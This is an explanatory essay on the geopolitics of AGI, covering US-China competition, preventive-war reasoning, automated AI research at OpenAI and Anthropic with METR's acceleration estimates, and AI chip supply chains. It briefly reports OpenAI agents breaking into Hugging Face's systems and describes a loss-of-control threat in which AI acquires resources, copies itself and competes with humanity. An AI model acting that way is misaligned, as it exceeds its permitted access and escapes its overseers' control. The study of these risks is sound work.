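# The geopolitics of artificial general intelligence: automated AI research, manufacturing scale and counter-proliferation

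## What advanced AI could give a state, and the ideas borrowed from nuclear strategy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across most cognitive tasks, from writing software to planning a military campaign. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all of them. Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Strategists ask what would happen if one state had such systems before its rivals, and most of their writing concerns the United States and China.

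A modern AI model is a large mathematical function. Developers train it with a huge number of calculations that gradually adjust the values inside the function until its outputs become useful. These learned values are called the model weights. Compute is the amount of calculation available for training and running AI, and it depends mainly on how many chips a developer has and how good they are. Governments can count chips or stop them at a border because they are physical goods. Model weights are stored in a file, so a thief who copies it can run the model, but he still needs chips to do so at any scale.

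AGI has no agreed definition. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) define it as systems that match or exceed humans "at most economically useful cognitive work", and they think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. OpenAI writes of systems "generally smarter than humans", which is already some way towards superintelligence, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI "not a super useful term". Both remarks appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), which reports on a meeting of about 80 people from government, research and industry at the US Capitol in September 2025. One speaker there described AGI as on-demand cognitive labour, "millions of programmers limited not by their speed or ability, but solely by compute", another as "deception machines"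 that would keep governments in a permanent fog of war, and a third as a system that could greatly speed up AI research itself.

These people are describing different machines. A system that automates AI research might be poor at law or logistics, so it could pass the third speaker's test well before it passed the one set by Negele and colleagues. According to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), most definitions include human-level or better performance across a general range of tasks that matter, with some autonomy.

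The choice of definition also changes the advice governments get. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants recommended a US response to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

### How AGI could shift the balance of power

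Jacob Stokes, a former White House official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), he supposes that AGI is imminent or already here, without trying to predict whether it will come.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, puts economic growth and productive capacity first among the advantages AGI could give a state. If AGI can do most office and laboratory work, a country can add workers by adding chips. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he finds growth in the tens of percent a year plausible once robots do the physical work too. If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 30% a year while the other grows at 3%, the first is about ten times larger after a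 decade. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that under steady growth, a follower that reaches the same growth rate a few years late stays behind by a constant ratio. If growth keeps accelerating, the ratio widens, and the leader might gain a decisive advantage (a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others) without attacking anyone. The argument does not address whether other states would try to stop the leader.

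The next mechanism is influence over the global information environment. If other countries rely on a state's AI systems for news, teaching or administration, that state could shape what their citizens read. The "deception machines" from the Capitol meeting are a hostile use of the same power. Stokes wants the United States to offer other countries alternatives to authoritarian digital infrastructure.

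Writers disagree most sharply about the new military capabilities AI could provide. Aschenbrenner expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, including hacking that cripples much of an adversary's force and impenetrable missile defences. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that AGI will provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence against nuclear weapons. In his view, even a state with a vastly larger economy and better conventional forces could not safely invade a nuclear peer.

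Loss of control differs from the rest because the state that builds AGI may itself lose power. The fear is that AI systems will pursue goals their makers never intended and that nobody will be able to stop them. Chinese officials share this fear, at least in official documents. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that China's cyberspace regulator warned in its 2025 safety framework of "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", after which AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humanity for control.

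Stokes's last mechanism is downstream political effects. He seems to fear that social cohesion will break down at home or abroad, because he recommends programmes to prevent this by cushioning AGI's effects on society. Fearon has a similar worry. He thinks war between great powers is a smaller threat to national security than AGI in the hands of individuals and small groups, who might use it for mass subversion or to build biological weapons.

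None of the five follows automatically from having the best model. A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability, and it has little value until the leader converts it into wealth, power or influence. Stokes argues that this requires AGI to do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. The conversion may sometimes fail, for example because a state lacks the factories to build a missile it has designed, or because its army cannot absorb new software.

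RAND, the American research institute, makes the related argument that an early lead in AGI becomes lasting dominance if capability, real-world deployment and reinvestment feed one another, and otherwise remains temporary. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* goes further and holds that neither side is likely to get a lead large enough for hegemony, because that would take a breakthrough that the leader could defend against imitation. Imitation seems to be the crux. Aschenbrenner's picture requires progress too fast for followers to copy in time, but Stokes's caution would apply even then, because factories and armies change more slowly than software.

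### Whether China is in the race

Participants in the Capitol meeting warned against assuming a simple or symmetric race. Talk of a race supposes that both states have the same goal. The idea took hold early in Washington. Key members of the Biden administration became increasingly concerned with the prospect of AGI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. An article in China-US Focus treats American executive orders since Donald Trump's first term as a continuing strategy of leadership in AGI.

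Stokes considers four ways to interpret China's approach to AGI and concludes that it is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and may never do so.

Chinese policy documents support his view, partly because the term 通用人工智能 can mean either "general-purpose AI" or "AGI". ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* accepts that in 2017 the term could safely be read as "general-purpose AI". That reading is harder to defend for the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, which lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models. But the plan commits the government only to exploring development paths towards AGI, and according to Business Standard's *Beyond AI*, it also covers quantum technology, 6G, brain-computer interfaces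 and nuclear fusion.

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* dates Beijing's AGI ambition much earlier. In October 2018, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that AI was "a key strategic lever" in global technological competition and urged scientists to explore uncharted areas of the field. Jamestown treats the speech as implementing the AGI objectives of China's 2017 development plan. But that depends on the strong reading of the plan's wording, which ChinaTalk considers unreliable. The speech is good evidence that Xi considers AI very important, but weaker evidence that he was pursuing AGI.

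Others deny that China is aiming for AGI at all. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want a powerful general-purpose technology rather than AGI (Chan, 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). According to American Affairs, perhaps the most influential view in China, in both policy and practice, is that AI is something like electricity. The state's "AI Plus" programme, which spreads AI through existing industries, fits that view. So does the account in *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), which describes officials who want AI used at every level of the economy, where they can monitor and steer it. Chinese companies are a partial exception, because they are rushing to build world-class foundation models (large models that serve many purposes), though Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds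 them "playing a different game" from their American rivals.

China may also be pursuing AGI by a route that Americans do not recognise. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a nationwide move towards AI built into robots, drones and vehicles, which its Chinese advocates regard as a critical path to AGI. Many leading American companies are pursuing AGI through language models instead. An observer who counts only large language models could mistake the Chinese programme for ordinary industrial policy.

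There is some evidence of a two-sided race, but it is limited and much of it is recent. It is less clear how much the risk of conflict depends on both sides racing, because a government can fear a rival that is about to get AGI without wanting AGI itself. In September 2026, Mint quoted a senior Chinese official who called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. At the time, researchers in Chinese laboratories said they trailed the Americans by months or more.

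### Terms from nuclear strategy

Much of the vocabulary for that fear comes from the Cold War. Deterrence by punishment means preventing an act by threatening to retaliate, as the United States did when it threatened to destroy Soviet cities and industry if the Soviet Union attacked. Deterrence by denial means preventing an act by making it unlikely to succeed. Both superpowers put missiles in hardened silos so that many would survive a surprise attack. Deterrence by nuclear punishment works only if a state's nuclear forces can survive an attack and retaliate, which is called second-strike capability. Britain keeps a missile submarine hidden at sea at all times to maintain this capability.

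Nonproliferation means trying to limit the spread of a dangerous capability through controls, agreements and safeguards. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. Counter-proliferation covers active measures, from interdiction and sabotage to military strikes. In 2003, for example, Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. People already use the term for AI. A January 2025 memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, listed "counter-proliferation efforts" among the ways to protect AGI technologies and maintain US dominance (SCSP, 2025). This use stretches the term to include guarding one's own secrets.

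Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, applies the deterrence terms to a state that fears an attack on its AGI project. The state can practise denial by hardening and hiding its facilities, or punishment by threatening to retaliate. It can also reassure its rival, for example by being transparent or offering to share the technology. The threat of retaliation is less effective against sabotage than against a missile strike, whose source is obvious, because a victim of sabotage may never learn who was responsible.

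Nonproliferation transfers less well to AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, point out that nuclear technology has visible infrastructure and a narrow range of uses, whereas military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. Verifying that a state is keeping an agreement would therefore mean giving inspectors access to its military and commercial secrets.

### The commitment problem

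A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even if the rival has done no harm yet. Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) gave one reason a rational government might launch one, and Robert Powell developed the idea in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006). Because war destroys wealth, there should always be some peaceful division that leaves both sides better off than fighting. One obstacle to agreeing on it is that a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength. A declining state that knows this may prefer to fight now.

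In a hypothetical case, two states, Old and New, dispute a good worth 100. They are equally strong today and each holds 50. New will soon have AGI, and from then on the balance of power will leave Old with only 10. Each side would lose 15 in a war, whoever won.

If Old fights today, it has an even chance of winning the whole good, so it can expect 50 − 15 = 35. If it waits, it gets 10, so it fights. New also expects 35, which means the war destroys 30 in total. A permanent split of 40 for Old and 60 for New would have been better for both, and New would gladly sign such a treaty today. But once New has AGI, it would win a war nine times in ten and could expect 90 − 15 = 75 from fighting, which is more than the 60 it agreed to. Old can foresee this, so it has no reason to trust the promise. This can happen even if neither government is aggressive or badly informed.

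Whether Old fights depends on the size of the shift. If its share were going to fall only to 40, Old would wait, since war would bring it only 35. Speed also matters, because New can try to compensate Old while New is still weak. Suppose the good yields 100 every year, war would cost each side 15 every year, and New hands over the entire first year's yield. Over three years, peace then brings Old 100 + 10 + 10 = 120, against 105 from war. Over four years, war brings Old more, 140 against 130, and New has nothing more to offer in the first year. A slower decline is easier to compensate for, because Old could still fight next year at nearly the same odds, which gives New a reason to keep paying.

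Old may also doubt that AGI will change anything, because it is uncertain how far AGI would translate into power. Let *r* be the probability Old gives to the fall from 50 to 10, with no change otherwise. Waiting is then worth 50 − 40*r*, and war looks better once *r* exceeds 37.5%. Old's choice depends on what it believes, even if the belief is wrong. Mueller similarly argues about AGI in general that even if a disarming first strike is technically unrealistic, fear that a rival will soon be capable of one could set off a preventive attack.

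Nuclear weapons, by contrast, make war less attractive to Old. If war cost Old 45 instead of 15, fighting would leave it with 5, and it would accept its decline. A secure second-strike capability on New's side has roughly this effect. Old might still consider a smaller attack. Suppose a raid on New's data centres costs Old 15, keeps its share at 50 if it works and lets it fall to 10 if it fails. Success would gain Old 40, so the raid is worthwhile only if its chance of working is better than 15 in 40, again 37.5%. New can lower that chance by denial or raise the cost by threatening punishment. Proposals for mutual sabotage use the same calculation to deter any state from seeking dominance.

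Stokes divides the approach to AGI into four phases: both states are pursuing it, one is on the cusp, only one has it, and both have it. Old's temptation is greatest while New is on the cusp, when the shift is in sight but has not yet happened. Real governments may not know when they have reached that phase. Stokes concedes that the phases could blur if AGI arrives gradually or out of view. Sarah Kreps thinks a long period of such ambiguity would be more dangerous than AGI itself, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, disagrees because he thinks speed already makes companies cut corners on safety and security.

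Either country could be in Old's position. Stokes puts the United States there when he considers how it might respond if China were first. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, his options range from cyberattack and sabotage to missiles and bombs, which he calls the most dangerous choice. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, replied in *Military strikes on China's data centers* that talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure is "indistinguishable from terrorism".

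## AI systems that do AI research: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In the example of Old and New, Old's choice depended on how much power would shift and how soon. Automated AI research, in which AI systems design, train and test better AI systems, could make the shift larger and sooner. In this software feedback loop, better AI speeds up the research, which produces better AI, and the cycle can repeat on a fixed stock of chips. AI companies use the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) for the loop's end point, where an AI system builds its own successor with little or no human help.

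The feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research interests strategists because it might turn a small lead into a large one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out and disputes the argument that once AI can substantially speed up AI research, AGI and a decisive advantage are both close, which is a reason to race. Whether that follows depends on how fast the loop runs and how long it continues. OpenAI and Anthropic each published figures on their own automation in September 2026. In November, the evaluation group METR published its findings from 11 weeks inside Anthropic.

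### How better software speeds up its own improvement

The standard growth model of research needs only one equation. Let *A* be the level of software, meaning how much capability a developer gets out of a given amount of compute, and let *L* be research effort. Then

growth rate of *A* = *c* · *L*^λ · *A*^(−β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers working side by side duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find once the easy ones are gone.

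While humans supply the effort, *L* does not depend on *A*. In the long run, each doubling of effort brings λ/β doublings of software efficiency, a ratio usually called *r*. If AI supplies all the effort, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so *L* rises in proportion to *A* and the right-hand side becomes *c* · *A*^(λ−β). If *r* exceeds 1, the exponent is positive and each improvement brings the next one sooner, while if *r* is below 1, progress continues but slows.

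With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and each doubling of software takes 7% less time than the previous one. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, then take 7.5 times as long as the first. With β = 0.75, *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 11% longer than the previous one, and ten take 16.7 times as long as the first. The two paths are hard to tell apart early on, since the first three doublings take 2.8 times as long as the first on the faster path and 3.3 times as long on the slower one. The equation also implies that the faster path reaches infinite software in a finite time, so it must stop holding at some point before then.

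Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimate it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, that a value above 1 is plausible for AI software as a whole. A later Forethought paper by Davidson and Tom Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. They estimate about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

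A range that wide gives little indication of whether growth would accelerate or fade. The estimates also come from a period when human researchers had more compute every year, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from their ideas. Many specialists nevertheless take the fast case seriously. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI experts. More than half of them thought it at least as likely as not that technological development would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. The paper also calls David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* perhaps one of the strongest replies. Thorstad doubts that growth could stay so fast for long as good ideas get harder to find.

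### The objection that experiments need chips

The equation leaves out compute, which may be its biggest weakness. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and a million automated researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting to use them. How much this matters depends on how well more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is well above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for scarce compute, but if it is near zero, compute limits progress and they add almost nothing.

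In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily research labour can substitute for compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline version, the two substitute for each other easily. When they allowed for experiments near the frontier becoming more expensive as the best models grow, labour and compute became complements, so a shortage of compute would hold back progress. Data on four companies over a decade are too limited to settle which version is right.

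Davidson replies that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments every year. Automated researchers might also choose their experiments better, stop bad runs early and learn more from small models. The main question is whether lessons from small models hold for large ones. If they often do not, full-scale experiments remain necessary, and the compute those need does not fall while frontier models keep growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also takes the objection seriously, calling compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

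People can also be the bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint as Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more of the company's code. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computer science, which says that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. If AI does half the work instantly and the other half takes as long as before, the whole job is only twice as fast.

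### How much of the research AI does

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The main figure behind the announcement is that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total was still below the humans'. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing and running code.) eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Because it measures hours rather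 than results, an agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours finding a better training method.

OpenAI's data on finished tasks are more informative. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The definition of an intern also includes longer tasks, of several days, and OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks get more complex. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. By this measure, success rates generally rose between January and July. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam, a sceptic of fast takeoff scenarios, reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

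Anthropic uses a different measure, the R&D Automation Index, which sorts the company's AI research by who does the work. Its scale, developed by Epoch AI, runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does it with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no area in which Claude had reached AL5.

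Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used AI to rate them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company mentions the risk of letting AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A model that overrates its own contribution would inflate the figure, and so would researchers who simply write down more of what they delegate.

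Even a perfect index would not measure the pace of progress. If the 26% of work that Claude led took no time and nothing else changed, Anthropic's research would be only 1.35 times faster. The actual effect could be larger, since AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, if Claude mainly leads tasks that were not holding up other work.

Both companies describe roughly the same division of labour. High-level planning is a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write, and people still decide which ideas to pursue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) found that Claude was about as good as skilled people at running an already specified experiment, but worse at choosing goals.

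### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

The loop's effect on a lead depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August risk report, Anthropic said its models had not reached that point. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model in September, it reported no sustained twofold acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The later card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, put the speed-up at 1.7 times.

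METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a higher figure. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

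METR's main evidence is the trend in Anthropic's models' scores on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

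The figure of 1.9 depends on how one draws the curve. METR's alternative methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including the models of all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the acceleration would be an artefact. The index also covers only well-specified tasks, the kind that a program or another model can grade. AI researchers should be strongest on these tasks, so messier abilities may be improving more slowly.

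The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez considers other possible causes. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR thinks they do not explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic without AI would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed, and AI multiplies this by about 1.6.

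Readers cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's researchers also disagreed about what the data meant. AP reported that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to go public. A company in that position might want investors to hear that its research is accelerating, but it would have less reason to want an outside group to find that it had passed its own safety threshold. METR's independence eases both concerns, but only for readers who trust its judgement.

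Anthropic's staff believe the effect is much larger. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. A twelvefold gain on 55% of the work, with the rest unchanged, would only double the overall pace. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions, and for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially long before full automation. METR now believes that this is roughly what has happened.

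Anthropic now partly agrees with METR. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two of the company's documents. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says it does not think this model meets the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain. In a 10 November amendment to its share prospectus, Anthropic says the company has met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company is heading. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

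METR's result is the best evidence so far that the loop has begun, but it provides almost no information about *r*. While AI is taking over a growing share of the work, progress speeds up whether *r* is 0.8 or 1.2. The difference appears once AI does nearly all the work and little is left to automate. thezvi's "naive extrapolation", which puts full RSI less than a year away, assumes that the remaining human work is as easy to automate as the work already automated. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

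No one has observed the loop running on a fixed stock of chips. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, though no faster than before, and OpenAI says its available compute has grown significantly since 2025. If extra chips had supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress and kept supplying the same amount, progress from software would have had to speed up about 2.8 times for total progress to be 1.9 times as fast. That would be impressive, but it might stall without more chips if Whitfill and Wu's second version is right.

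### What the loop does to a lead

Suppose the leader is four months ahead when it automates its research, which then runs five times faster. The follower needs four months to reach the level at which it can automate too. In that time the leader makes 4 × 5 = 20 months of progress at the old pace, so its lead grows from four months to 20. If automation makes research only 1.2 times faster, the lead grows to only 4.8 months. METR's low, central and high figures for Anthropic fall between these two speedups.

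| Speed of research once automated | Gap when the follower automates, in months at the former pace |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 4.8 |
| 1.3 times (METR's low figure) | 5.2 |
| 2 times (METR's central figure) | 8 |
| 3 times (METR's high figure) | 12 |
| 5 times | 20 |

Rodriguez illustrates such a gap with Claude's progress over two years. In late 2023 Claude was a chatbot that could not process photos. By late 2025, according to Anthropic, it could work on its own for more than 30 hours and build an entire messaging app. A 20-month gap would mean a somewhat smaller difference in capability, if progress at the earlier pace remained equally useful.

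But the lead, measured in time, has not grown. Once the follower has automated its research, it also moves five times faster and covers the 20 months of progress in four. If both have the same chips and the same *r*, the follower stays four months behind, however fast the leader improves. The loop increases how much capability the leader gains in those four months. So the leader's systems are far better than its rival's for a period, and it would have to turn them into power within months. A cyberattack might be easier to carry out in that time than building a new missile force.

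The payoffs in this situation look like a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the case for racing with a matrix in which each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Only the order of the numbers matters, and a large jump at the moment of automation would be a reason to accept that order, because being late would be so harmful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this case for racing because a state can influence whether its rival races. They also think a race would raise the risk of preventive war and of losing control of the AI systems.

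Several things could shrink the gap, and the simplest is copying. If the leader is progressing at five times the former pace and spies obtain a model that is two months old by the time the follower can use it, the follower is behind by ten months of progress at the former pace instead of 20. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Know-how might be as valuable as the model. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that details of the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster. If he is right, a rival could start its own loop earlier by learning how Anthropic's works.

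Diminishing returns would also bring the gap back down, even without theft. Suppose the leader runs out of easy improvements after its 20 months of progress and returns to its former pace. The follower reaches the same point four months later, when the leader is only four months of ordinary progress ahead.

A compute shortage can narrow or widen the gap, depending on which country it affects. A shortage that holds the leader to a speed of 2 instead of 5 cuts the gap from 20 months to 8. If the shortage instead holds only the follower to 2 after it automates, the leader would gain a further three months of progress at the former pace every month, and the delay would no longer be constant. The two countries' relative supply of chips may therefore matter more than which one automates first.

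The leader can also lose time through its own caution. OpenAI stopped one type of training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A complete two-week stop would use up about an eighth of a four-month lead. If research were moving at five times its old speed, the stop would also forgo progress that once took ten weeks. A pause therefore sacrifices more progress when the systems are changing fastest and most need checking.

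### Whether a rival government could tell

Much of the danger of a preventive attack comes from what the weaker side believes, so it matters whether a government could tell that a rival's loop had started. Public models are poor evidence of this. Anthropic says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. The acceleration METR found depends on three internal models, which were trained between July and October and were still unreleased when METR published. thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at the public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. A government relying on public models could therefore miss several months of acceleration, which is the whole lead in the example.

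Satellite pictures would not help much either, because the software loop needs no new building and a data centre probably looks the same from outside whether its chips serve customers or run research agents. Monitoring electricity use would also have missed a large shift at OpenAI in August, when the company restricted work on Astra, then its most advanced model. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class training fell by 59.2% in the workloads OpenAI analysed. Other models took up about 85% of the difference, so total use barely moved.

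A spy inside the company could do better by looking at signs such as the number of agents at work (about 30,000 at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August), the share of tasks they lead and the test scores of unreleased models. But METR had much of this information for 11 weeks, with the company's cooperation, and its estimate still ranged from 1.3 to 3. In the four-month example, that range means a gap of anywhere from about five months to a year. A foreign intelligence service with a few stolen documents would presumably be less certain, and it would also have to consider whether the documents were planted.

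Openness may help some governments. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, by Ghaffary, reports that Anthropic plans to host outside evaluators and give them access comparable to its own employees'. Foreign officials can read what the evaluators publish, but they cannot know what a company has redacted and may not believe the rest.

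Rendall and colleagues worry that two sides could go to war, each expecting to win, because AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. A government can also overestimate AI progress by mistaking a company's promotion of its research before a share sale for evidence of a runaway loop. Anthropic's statement of 10 November could lead to either mistake because it concerns models the company had not yet built.

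## AI chip production in Taiwan and in China

How much automated research a country can do depends partly on its supply of chips. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them, mostly in Taiwan. China is building its own supply chain, but without the most advanced chipmaking machines.

### How an AI chip is made

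An AI chip starts as a design for billions of transistors (tiny switches) and the wires between them. Nvidia is the largest designer, ahead of Google, Amazon and AMD. In China, the largest is Huawei, with Cambricon a distant second. Nvidia has no factories and sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others.

The foundry uses light to print the design onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer, in a step called lithography. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. ASML usually delivers them more than a year after the order. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures such dependence with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares. Leading-edge lithography has a single supplier, so it scores 100² = 10,000. US agencies call a market highly concentrated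 above 1,800.

US export controls keep these machines out of China, and Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own before 2030. SMIC, China's main foundry, uses an older kind of machine and has to print the same layer several times, which is slower and more expensive. Its most advanced chips depend on immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* presents mass production of Chinese lithography machines as a sign that the gap is closing, but the machine it describes is a "dry" model.

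A fabrication plant, or fab, makes chips by alternating printing with etching and other steps. TSMC is the leading manufacturer, and Samsung and Intel are the only other companies near the frontier. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), a cutting-edge fab costs tens of billions of dollars and depends on know-how that is hard to copy. TSMC announced its first fab in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. The process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, while SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million.

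The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply it with data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make essentially all of it. A new memory fab usually takes two years or more to build. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity.

Packaging joins the processor and memory on a base with thousands of fine wires. TSMC does close to 90% of the advanced packaging for AI chips. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that packaging also affects how many expensive parts end up in working products, since one bad joint can waste several. Amkor, an American company, began building a packaging plant in Arizona in October 2025 and plans to start production there in early 2028. Packaging is one of China's strengths,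 because foreign companies have outsourced this work to Chinese firms for decades.

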